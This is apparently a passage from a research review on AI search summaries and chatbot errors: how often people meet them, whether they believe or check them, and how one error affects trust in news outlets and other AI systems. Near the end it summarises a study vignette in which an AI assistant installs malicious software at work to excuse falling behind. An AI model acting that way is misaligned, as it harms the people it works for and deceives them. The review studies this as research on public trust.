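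Even 51 million errors an hour can mean only a few per person. Pew's 900 participants made 68,879 distinct searches in a month, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary, or about 14 per person. At Oumi's later error rate of 9 percent, the average participant would have seen just over one wrong summary that month. If 43 percent of the same searches had produced a summary, as in Similarweb's more recent estimate, the average would have been about three wrong summaries. Participants varied a lot, since 42 percent made no search that produced a summary. The average also leaves out searches on devices that Pew did not track.

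An error in this count may also matter little. Search Engine Land lists an overview that gave the correct age at which the former baseball pitcher Dick Drago died, but the wrong date. The total also doesn't subtract the errors people would have met without the overviews. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. If the average web page that someone would otherwise have opened is wrong 9 percent of the time, then the 51 million errors an hour would represent no net loss.

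### Who uses chatbots for news

Far fewer people get news from chatbots than use search engines that show AI summaries. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, found that 10 percent of respondents worldwide used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025. Only 1 percent called AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe.

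In the youngest age group, 17 percent of people used chatbots for news, compared with 5 percent in the oldest, and use grew fastest among those aged 25 to 34. Interest in news matters about as much as age. Among people who said they were extremely interested in news, 19 percent used chatbots for it, compared with 7 percent of those who were not very interested. Extremely interested users are probably better placed than most to notice a chatbot's errors, because they are likely to have read about the story elsewhere. But they may also ask about more obscure or disputed stories, where chatbots make more mistakes.

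Only 20 percent of respondents trust news from chatbots, but the share is 44 percent among chatbot users and 17 percent among non-users. The Reuters Institute takes this gap as a sign that users think chatbots perform reasonably well. That may be right, but people who distrust chatbots are also less likely to start using them, which would produce a gap even if nobody's opinion changed with experience. Respondents answered at a single point in time, so the survey can't separate these explanations. A general statement of trust also doesn't show whether someone would believe a particular wrong answer.

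These figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which people choose to use. They leave out people who read the AI summaries that Google shows by default at the top of a results page. Users who don't want a summary have to add "-AI" to the search or switch to a different results tab. In Pew's browsing data, 58 percent of participants made at least one search in March 2025 that produced a summary. That figure covers a whole month, one country and every subject, so it isn't directly comparable with 10 percent a week for news. But it suggests that surveys of chatbot use capture only a small part of the audience for AI answers.

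Adding a question about AI summaries to the survey would only partly solve this. People may forget a few sentences they skimmed while looking for something else, or may think of them as "what Google said". Someone who reads an overview about an election and clicks nothing would probably report using a search engine. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that AI summaries may already influence what its respondents report about search.

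The companies' figures are much larger, but they count users rather than answers to factual questions. Google reported 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in July 2025, according to Chandler. In the same month, OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) cites these numbers and an OpenAI study that classified 49 percent of ChatGPT messages as asking for something, 40 percent as getting a task done and 11 percent as expressing something. An estimate of ChatGPT's factual errors based on all 18 billion messages would therefore include billions of requests to draft an email or fix code.

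### How many people check

The Reuters Institute asked people who use chatbots for news how often they click through to the original sources. Across 27 countries, 4 percent of respondents said they always or often do, compared with 19 percent for search engines and 17 percent for social media. These percentages are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who never use a chatbot for news. Only 9 percent of respondents in those countries used chatbots for news, so a little under half of those users said they always or often click through, although with such small rounded numbers the true share could be anywhere from just over a third to just over a half. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* sets the 4 percent beside the 44 percent of active users who trust AI news, which makes it look as though only one user in 25 regularly opens a source.

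Chatbot users who click links seem more inclined to check than those who click from search or social media. They were less likely to say they click for more detail (51 percent, compared with 59 percent of search users and 60 percent of social media users) and more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. But people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible, and the Reuters Institute warns that these answers may not match behaviour.

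Browsing records show much less clicking than people report. Pew logged the pages participants visited, using an app they had agreed to install. When a search produced an AI summary, participants clicked on a link in the summary in 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 percent. When there was no summary, they clicked on a result in 15 percent. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

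The 1 percent figure is consistent with the survey. Its respondents were unusually keen news readers describing their general habits with chatbots, while Pew recorded individual searches on every subject. A person who opens one source in twenty might sincerely say they do so "often". For most purposes the browsing data is more useful, because it shows how many answers people accept or ignore without opening a source.

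Google dismissed the Pew study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The study's timing is a real weakness. Pew checked for summaries by rerunning participants' March searches in mid-April, rather than capturing the pages they saw, so it will have put some searches in the wrong group. If those mistakes were random, they would make searches with and without summaries look more alike, and the true difference in clicking would be larger than Pew found.

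More seriously, the two groups contained different kinds of searches. Summaries appeared for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8 percent of one- or two-word searches, many of which presumably come from people trying to reach a particular site. Someone who wants a single fact often has less reason to click, with or without a summary. So Pew's comparison doesn't establish that summaries cut clicking by nearly half, though they could well account for some of the difference.

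Click rates were low before AI summaries, too. Even without a summary, Pew's participants clicked on a result in fewer than one visit in six. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports a much larger study by the company SparkToro, which also counted clicks on advertisements and Google's own services. It found that 68 percent of US searches ended without a click in early 2026, up from 60 percent in 2024. The rise is substantial, but most searches already ended without a click when overviews were new, because people found what they wanted on the results page or gave up.

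Clicking is an imperfect measure of checking. Punwasi had reason to doubt the Hulk Hogan answer without opening anything, so a browsing log would show no click. The log also wouldn't show whether someone compared the summary with what they already knew or asked a friend. A second Google search is a sensible way to check a doubtful answer, but it would appear in Pew's data as "continuing to search".

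Some people click the links and still don't learn whether the answer is right, as would have happened to anyone who opened those under the Bob Marley museum's date. The ordinary results may offer a better check. Grossman and colleagues compared the pages an overview cited with those on the first page of ordinary results and found that, on average, only 18 percent of the combined list appeared in both. A reader who scrolls past the overview will therefore mostly find pages it did not cite, although these may repeat the same mistake.

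Someone who returns to an overview to find a mistake may no longer see it, because an overview's sources change more from one search to the next than ordinary results do. When Grossman and colleagues ran identical searches twice at the same time, the two overviews shared an average of 66 percent of their combined sources, compared with 78 percent for ordinary results. Small changes in wording, such as "what's" instead of "what is", reduced the overlap further, and the overview's text tended to change along with its sources.

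Many chatbot answers cite no source. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026) reports a Similarweb finding that only 6.8 percent of ChatGPT queries on US desktop computers produced an answer with a citation by May 2026. Requests to draft a letter or write code rarely need a citation, so this doesn't mean that 93 percent of factual answers lack one. But readers of an uncited answer have to find their own way to check it. Some ask a chatbot, and a third of those who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they use them to assess how reliable a news source is. This can help when the doubtful claim came from somewhere else, but it is a much weaker check on the chatbot's own answer.

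### How much of it is political

Politics makes up a small share of what people discuss with assistants. Zu analysed 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 in three public datasets and found political content in 3.9 percent. The broad definition included court rulings, taxes, benefits and official forms as well as parties and elections. The labelling software was also more likely to count a non-political message as political than to miss a political one, so the share may be somewhat too high.

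The share depended heavily on where the conversations came from. It was 3.3 percent in a dataset from a free ChatGPT service whose users had agreed to release their conversations, and 3.9 percent in one from a site for comparing models. It was 18.7 percent in a third dataset, of conversations people had chosen to share by public link, presumably because people are more likely to share a debate about immigration than a request to reformat a spreadsheet. None of the three is a representative sample of users, and Zu warns against treating the results as population estimates.

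Even if only 1 percent of the messages that ChatGPT handled each week in mid-2025 were political, that would be 180 million a week. Most such messages probably ask for facts. In Zu's data, 64.7 percent of political messages sought information or an explanation, while 9.4 percent expressed an opinion or made an argument. Elections and voting accounted for 4.8 percent of political conversations in the largest dataset, compared with about 18.7 percent each for government services and for policy and legislation. Researchers who study only election questions will therefore miss most of the political errors that people could meet, including wrong answers about who qualifies for a benefit or how to appeal a decision.

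Political use was also more common where reliable information may be harder to find. Zu found political content in 4.0 percent of conversations from countries classed as authoritarian or not free, compared with 3.1 percent of those from democratic or free countries. This may be because people use assistants in place of censored or distrusted news. If so, they might gain more from a correct answer than people who can choose among good newspapers, and find it harder to notice a wrong one. But Zu also notes that people who can reach these services in such countries may be more politically engaged than average.

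Some search overviews also take sides on political questions. Grossman and colleagues searched 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. Of the resulting overviews, 33.4 percent began with a yes or a no, though some of these gave the other side further down. An accuracy test built on settled facts would not count these as errors, but Wachter and colleagues include one-sided answers to contested questions in what they call careless speech.

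The researchers also worry that overviews about politicians rely on less credible sources, but the difference they found is slight. Among sources with a credibility rating, 11.4 percent of those cited in overviews had a medium or low one, compared with 10.6 percent in ordinary results. About half of all the sources had no rating. The researchers didn't grade the overviews for accuracy, and Zu classified what users wrote but not the assistants' replies. Both studies describe the political questions that bring people to an AI answer, but neither measured how often the answer was wrong.

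## Experiments on belief: what people take from a wrong answer

Usage data can show that someone saw a wrong answer, but not whether they believed it. Researchers test belief with experiments, usually by planting an error in an answer and then asking people what they think. The comparison group determines what the result means. If the other participants got a correct answer, the experiment shows how much people's beliefs depend on what the assistant tells them. If they got no answer or used a search engine, it shows whether the assistant left people better or worse informed than they would otherwise have been, which is necessary for estimating net harm.

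### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An error does little harm if readers spot it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can in a study of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of a chatbot conversation about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong plant advice was to water every day, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

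Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63, on a five-point scale. They were slightly more wary of the medical answers, but about as wary of the correct dose as of the dangerous one. Rating an answer as accurate is not quite the same as believing it, and participants did not have to act on the advice. Still, if people can barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones by reading them, they have little basis for deciding which to check.

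*When Hallucinations Travel* examines how false AI claims affect decisions, using two preregistered studies with 295 and 242 participants. Participants read standard information about medications, received an AI reply containing false claims of varying severity, and then chose a medication. More severe falsehoods changed how participants understood a risk and how they weighed how quickly a drug works against how long it lasts. They also left participants less sure which claims had come from the AI, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism.

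In the second study, participants explained their choices aloud. Those who had received the more severe falsehoods used more of the false material in their reasoning, examined it less critically and relied less on the original information. The effects were more limited when participants later passed information on or reflected on what they had done. An invented mechanism may be especially likely to persist because it gives people a reason they can reuse after forgetting where they got it. People who misremember the source would also have no cause to drop the claim when they learned that the chatbot was unreliable. Both studies are better evidence of how a falsehood enters someone's thinking than of how many people a typical falsehood would mislead.

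Planted errors can also alter what people remember of what they read. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which participants read an article and some then used a misleading chatbot. Misleading chatbots produced the most false memories and also made participants less confident in their correct ones. The researchers tested memory immediately, using an article with no personal importance to the participants, so the false memories may not have lasted.

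### When Google is one click away

Most people who use a chatbot can also search the web, and being able to check answers easily might keep them from accepting its errors. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this with 199 participants. Each answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer, with working links, appeared beside each question and was wrong on three of the six. Participants could click a button to see Google's results for the question or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

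The chatbot still had a large influence. The odds that a participant's final answer was right were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, a gap equivalent to, for example, the one between success rates of 25 and 72 percent. But the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how many participants would have gone wrong anyway. The researchers chose each wrong answer from the most common misleading search results, so someone using only Google could easily have picked the same one.

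One of the supposed errors is also debatable. The answer key lists 2009, when France did so, as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and lists 2000 as wrong. Estonia created a legal basis for internet access in 2000, and sources disagree about whether that qualifies. Participants did worst on this question by a wide margin.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened one. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This fits the screenshot experiment, because people who can't recognise an error have no reason to check that answer in particular. When they did check, they ran their own searches, and only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages they opened were ones the chatbot had linked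 to.

Opening more websites did not predict better answers either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that many participants stopped once they found one page that agreed with the chatbot. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers recommend this as a way to check. The support for that advice is weak, because participants did no better on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. The habit may be more common among people who are already good at finding answers.

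Trust helped participants when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its errors, but also more of its correct answers. The chatbot in this experiment was wrong half the time, which makes suspicion look more useful than it usually is. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, a user who distrusts every answer equally will, on average, reject nine correct answers for every error they reject.

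Yazan and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that compared people who used an AI system or a search engine with people who did not. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked people medical questions and found that those with access to an AI system consulted other sources less and were less accurate overall than those without it. Aslett and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments on ordinary web searches and found that searching for information about false or misleading articles made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate them as true. Both AI assistants and search engines can therefore leave people worse informed than they would have been without them.

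### Detail, tone and warmth

The careless speech argument depends on the assumption that fluent, confident answers are more convincing than tentative ones. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this by varying how detailed an answer was and how confident it sounded. Their 304 American participants judged factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI response and then judged them again.

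Participants moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points when it hedged, 15.6 when it sounded neutral and 13.2 when it used emphatic phrases such as "undoubtedly". Emphatic answers were no better than hedged ones at getting people to switch sides. Extra facts, figures and citations moved participants about 4 points further in the researchers' statistical model. The most persuasive style was therefore a neutral tone with plenty of supporting detail, which is roughly how assistants write by default.

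The AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct, so the study did not test the effect of errors. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.3 to 80.0 percent after they read the answers. If detail has the same effect when it is wrong, a false answer with two citations and a statistic would mislead more people than one without them. That is a reasonable guess, but false details also give a knowledgeable reader more chances to notice the error.

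In 19.3 percent of all trials, participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. The researchers had excluded ten people who scored below 50 percent on the factual questions. The AI was always right on those questions, so the exclusions probably removed some of the people who resisted it most, though ten is too few to change the averages much.

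Yazan and colleagues tested friendliness by giving half their participants a "warm" chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. The estimated effect was almost the same size for right answers but narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. A simpler reading is that a friendly tone may make people agree a little more with whatever the chatbot tells them, though even that is uncertain with 199 participants.

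### An early chatbot as a fact-checker

The study that best measures harm from an assistant's mistakes against a group that saw no AI answer tested an obsolete model, ChatGPT 3.5. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's fact checks, a third could choose whether to see them, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people. Some participants in each group said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

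ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about thirteen. The researchers measured "discernment", the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

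The average obscures two clearer harms. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 percentage points compared with the group that saw no fact check. When ChatGPT said it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points. The first figure is about the closest these experiments come to directly estimating how often people accept a wrong answer, and it suggests that a wrong verdict changed the mind of roughly one person in eight. However, it rests on only four headlines, and the second figure rests on two. The second result is also a reason for caution about advising models to admit uncertainty, because some readers seem to have taken an honest "I don't know" as a sign that the story might be true.

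Newer models would make far fewer of these mistakes. ChatGPT 3.5 often had no information about the event in a headline, but current assistants can search the web, and the best ones did well on multiple-choice questions about the day's news in Stanford's audit. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

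Better models make fewer errors, but they don't necessarily make people better at rejecting the errors that remain. People may become less careful as they grow used to good answers. If the error rate halved, the share of errors people believe would have to double to cancel the benefit. If that share rose from 20 to 30 percent while the error rate fell from 10 to 5 percent, the number of people misled per thousand answers would still fall from 20 to 15.

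### Experiments in which people ended up better informed

The same trust in assistants can also correct false beliefs. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, recruited 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election and asked them to rate political statements on a five-point scale. Participants in the control group then saw three other people's responses and could revise their own. The rest saw two people's responses and a message from a chatbot, which adapted its argument to each participant's likely news sources and style of reasoning.

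Beliefs moved toward the truth by 0.35 points on average with the chatbot and by 0.10 without it. Participants could choose whom to follow in later rounds, and 70.2 percent of those offered the chatbot followed it at least once. The people they chose to follow also had more accurate views than those the control group chose. But the researchers had told the chatbot which statements were true, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if it had been wrong about one statement in ten. Presumably some participants would have followed it away from the truth.

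In the UK AI Security Institute's trials, people learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines. The trials are a fairer test of everyday use because the chatbots in the main trial had no such help. In that trial, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 UK residents each research two of four political topics and used the other two as a comparison. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral. In the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that effect by only 0.02 (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.13).

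This is good evidence against a large difference, but the interval still allows for a chatbot that taught people anywhere from a third less than a search engine to half more. The researchers treat the two tools as practically equivalent because the interval encloses the range of effects they had defined in advance as negligible, but equivalence normally requires the interval to fit inside that range. In a second trial, with 1,711 participants, telling GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views made no detectable difference, and neither did telling it to be persuasive. Chatbot users also finished their research sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

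Participants rated a fixed list of statements, so the trial could not measure whether they believed errors that were not on the list, such as a statistic about prison sentences that a chatbot might have invented. The trial shows that chatbots did not increase belief in the false claims the researchers selected. Both groups could still have picked up unlisted errors, from chatbots or from websites, and the trial can't show which group picked up more.

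Taylor and Richey likewise found little difference in learning overall, but people who used ChatGPT directly understood what they had researched better than Google users did. The benefit may depend on how people use the tool. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 political conversations between 152 people and a chatbot tutor. Fuller explanations were linked directly to greater confidence, but to gains in knowledge only through the mental effort users put in. The study had no group without a chatbot, so these are associations, but they suggest that someone who passively reads a good explanation may feel better informed without having learned much.

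### Good answers that people did not use

People can also end up worse informed because they fail to take the right answer from an assistant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

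When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. In conversations with participants, the models did so in 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time.

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out important information. They did so in their first message in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models made mistakes too. Two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

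Most of the remaining loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were on the doctors' list. Participants kept an average of 1.3, and 38.7 percent of those were on the list. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using models. If a third of the people using models succeeded, about 47 percent of the control group would have. So the models left people with a poorer understanding of what might be wrong, but Bean and colleagues found no sign that they made people's decisions worse. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do, and most people in each group chose wrongly. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the models, because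 control participants could use familiar methods while the others had to use a model the researchers assigned. The models are also from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions.

The trial suggests that audits alone are not a reliable way to estimate harm. An audit that graded the models' replies to complete descriptions would have rated the models highly at naming conditions but missed most of what went wrong. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, and these did better than the real people.

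### Whether repetition makes an error more believable

If an assistant repeats a mistake, the repetition itself may make the mistake seem truer. People rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, a pattern called the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). They asked students to judge plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements repeated each time, whether they were true or false, but not for new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

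*Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted facts participants knew. The increase gets smaller with each repetition. *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure made the most difference. The effect also fades with time. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found that it was much weaker after a month than on the same day, though still detectable.

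None of the experiments on assistants described above showed people the same error again on another day, so we can't tell from them whether the effect is stronger or weaker when the source is a chatbot. There is no obvious reason why a chatbot's sentence would not become familiar in the same way. Whether people see the same error twice matters more. The average participant in Pew's browsing study would have seen only one to three wrong summaries a month, probably about different things, and an assistant may give a different answer the next time someone asks. Repetition is more likely if other websites copy the error, or if a user asks the same chatbot to confirm what it has just told them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to ask the chatbot provided further questions and less likely to open other sources.

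Repetition also strengthens belief in true statements. An assistant that is right nine times in ten exposes people to far more true statements than false ones. The illusory truth effect would worsen the assistant's impact on public knowledge only if its errors were repeated disproportionately often, for example because people found them more surprising and shared them more.

### Confidence labels and sources as a remedy

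One possible remedy is for the assistant to signal which answers deserve a second look. The screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues mainly tested this idea. Some participants saw no signal. Others saw a label giving high or low confidence, a figure of 85 or 30 percent, a more prominent confidence bubble, icons showing that the answer had sources, or those icons with a supporting statement, such as that plant experts agreed.

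The confidence labels made little difference. Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62, almost exactly the same gap as between correct and wrong answers.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how well accurate labels would work. But the effects of correctness and confidence appeared to add together, which allows a rough estimate. If every correct answer had carried a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the gap in their ratings would have been about 0.3 points on the five-point scale instead of 0.15, which is still small. With badly calibrated labels, readers would rate wrong answers labeled high-confidence about as accurate as correct answers labeled low-confidence.

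After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer had a detectable effect on trust in the chatbot, while correctness had a very large one. Ordinary users are rarely told whether an answer is right. In interviews before the experiment, people disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. Someone who reads the label that last way would check the answer less than if there were no label.

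### How laboratory conditions affect the results

Experiments with planted errors can overstate or understate how often people accept errors in ordinary use. Researchers choose mistakes plausible enough to fool people, which makes acceptance look higher than it would be for a typical error, since some real errors are absurd. But they also plant many errors, and participants may become suspicious after a few wrong answers out of six. One of Yazan and colleagues' participants complained that the chatbots "were mostly wrong". People whose assistant has been right all week have had no such warning and may accept an error more readily.

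Payment probably makes people more careful. Yazan and colleagues offered a small reward for accuracy, and more than 60 percent of participants opened at least one other page for any given question. In Pew's browsing records, people clicked a link in an AI summary on 1 percent of visits. The two figures measure different things, but the large gap suggests that people check far more in an experiment than at home. Most people who began Yazan and colleagues' survey dropped out after the introduction, apparently because they did not want to install the tracking extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. On the other hand, nobody in these experiments had a real deadline, illness or bill at stake, and a patient with a frightening symptom has a stronger reason to seek a second opinion than a participant paid a few pounds to imagine having one.

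Almost all of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes of the answer. Some of the false beliefs would have faded by the next day, and others might have lasted. The conspiracy study in *Science* found lasting changes, but those followed a long, tailored conversation about something participants cared about. Someone who reads a wrong museum date once may forget it within days.

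## Trust contagion: whether an assistant's error casts doubt on other sources

A wrong answer can change how someone treats its source even after they have forgotten the answer. Distrust may also spread to other sources, which is one form of trust contagion. An assistant's error could lower trust in the newspaper the assistant cited, in other AI systems or in news generally. Trust can also spread, as when a familiar newspaper's name makes an assistant's answer more credible.

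An error that a reader doesn't notice can mislead them, but it gives them no reason to trust anyone less. In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as correct ones, so most errors probably didn't reduce anyone's trust. A single error both misleads a reader and reduces their trust only if they first believe it and later find out it was wrong. An estimate that counted both harms for every error would therefore be too high.

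### From an assistant to the outlet it cites

When an assistant garbles a newspaper's report, readers may blame the newspaper. The most direct evidence is a 2025 survey by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, in which 35 percent of UK adults agreed with holding the news source responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The survey covered 2,000 people across the country, according to the British trade publication Press Gazette. In the same survey, 36 percent thought AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, and 31 percent thought the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules. Only 23 percent said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary introduced the error.

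The gap between 35 and 23 percent suggests that the result depends on how the question is asked. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* describes companion research for the BBC, which consisted of six workshops and a 10-minute online survey of 2,000 adults aged 16 to 75 in April and May 2025. In that research, 63 percent looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible.

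The BBC concludes that an error in a summary can reduce trust in the outlet named beside it. This may be true, but holding an outlet responsible for an error is different from trusting it less. Someone might think a newspaper ought to police the use of its name and still trust its journalism as much as before. The respondents were also answering a general question, not reacting to a mistake they had just caught. People are often poor at predicting their own behaviour, and it is easy to say in a survey that an outlet should answer for an error. Evidence that people read a newspaper less after seeing a garbled summary that named it would be more convincing.

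An experiment on experts who use AI gives some reason to think that readers could blame the newspaper for an assistant's error. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports how 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, participants trusted the technician less on all three measures, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. However, a technician chooses to rely on the AI and is supposed to check its work, whereas a newspaper usually has no control over how an assistant summarises it.

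A reader who opens the cited article can also see that the newspaper got the story right. The newspaper is most at risk of losing trust when someone recognises a mistake from their own knowledge, sees the newspaper's name and doesn't click. This may be common among people who notice errors, since Pew's participants hardly ever clicked the links in AI summaries. A direct test would show people the same wrong answer, randomly assigning whether it names a newspaper, then reveal the mistake and record what they choose to read.

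### From one AI system to others

Researchers have studied more thoroughly how distrust spreads from one AI system to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise one AI system's failure to other systems more than they generalise one person's failure to other people. Its 13 preregistered studies, mostly about government services, had 3,724 participants. In one study, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

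On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in technology. In a later study, participants saw algorithms as much more alike than people are, and this perception statistically accounted for most of the gap. Scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference. When the researchers described the failing algorithm or person as part of a varied group, the gap disappeared.

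In the first studies, everyone had read about a failure, so the gap could simply have reflected a lower opinion of algorithms. The result with varied groups makes that less likely, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted under the new description. But comparing algorithms with people can't show whether participants generalised too much about algorithms or too little about people.

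More recent experiments mostly find the same pattern. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors. But it offers a different explanation, that people seemed to think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied wrongdoing rather than error. Their participants read about an assistant that installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, the story lowered participants' moral opinion of chatbot assistants as a group, but the same misconduct by a human lowered their opinion of human assistants about as much. In the second, misconduct by one named AI affected views of AIs in general, while misconduct by one named person did not affect views of humans in general. This looks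 like a double standard, but people already know humans very well, so one person's misconduct would be unlikely to change their view of humans in general.

Generalising from one AI to another may be more reasonable for assistants than for the systems Longoni and colleagues studied. State agencies build their own algorithms or buy them from different contractors, so a failure in Arkansas is little evidence about Kentucky's algorithm. Chatbots learn from much of the same text by similar methods, and the four in the broadcasters' audit had similar rates of significant accuracy problems. But in the midterm audit, Claude was wrong about voting procedures roughly three times as often as ChatGPT. Someone who catches one of them in a mistake has some reason to doubt the other, but not to assume that they are equally unreliable.

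People also carry expectations from one use of an assistant to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed by task, and participants estimated it as they worked. For every 10 points higher, on a scale of 100, that they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 or 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. The researchers treat any carryover as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict, because how well a system does one task is usually some evidence of how well it will do another. But carryover can raise trust as well as lower it, so a chatbot that corrects grammar well can gain trust on travel or voting that it hasn't earned.

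Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. This makes trust less likely to collapse suddenly after one mistake, but it also means opinions lag behind the facts. Google's overviews improved within four months on Oumi's test, but someone who formed a low opinion of them at the start could easily still have held it at the end.

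Trust depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study which found that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They infer too much from its failures on tasks people find easy and from its successes on tasks people find hard. An assistant that names a dead pope as the current one may therefore lose more trust than it should. A subtle legal error, of the kind that worries Wachter and colleagues, would do little to reduce trust even if a reader noticed it, because people expect law to be hard.

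### From awareness of AI fakes to news in general

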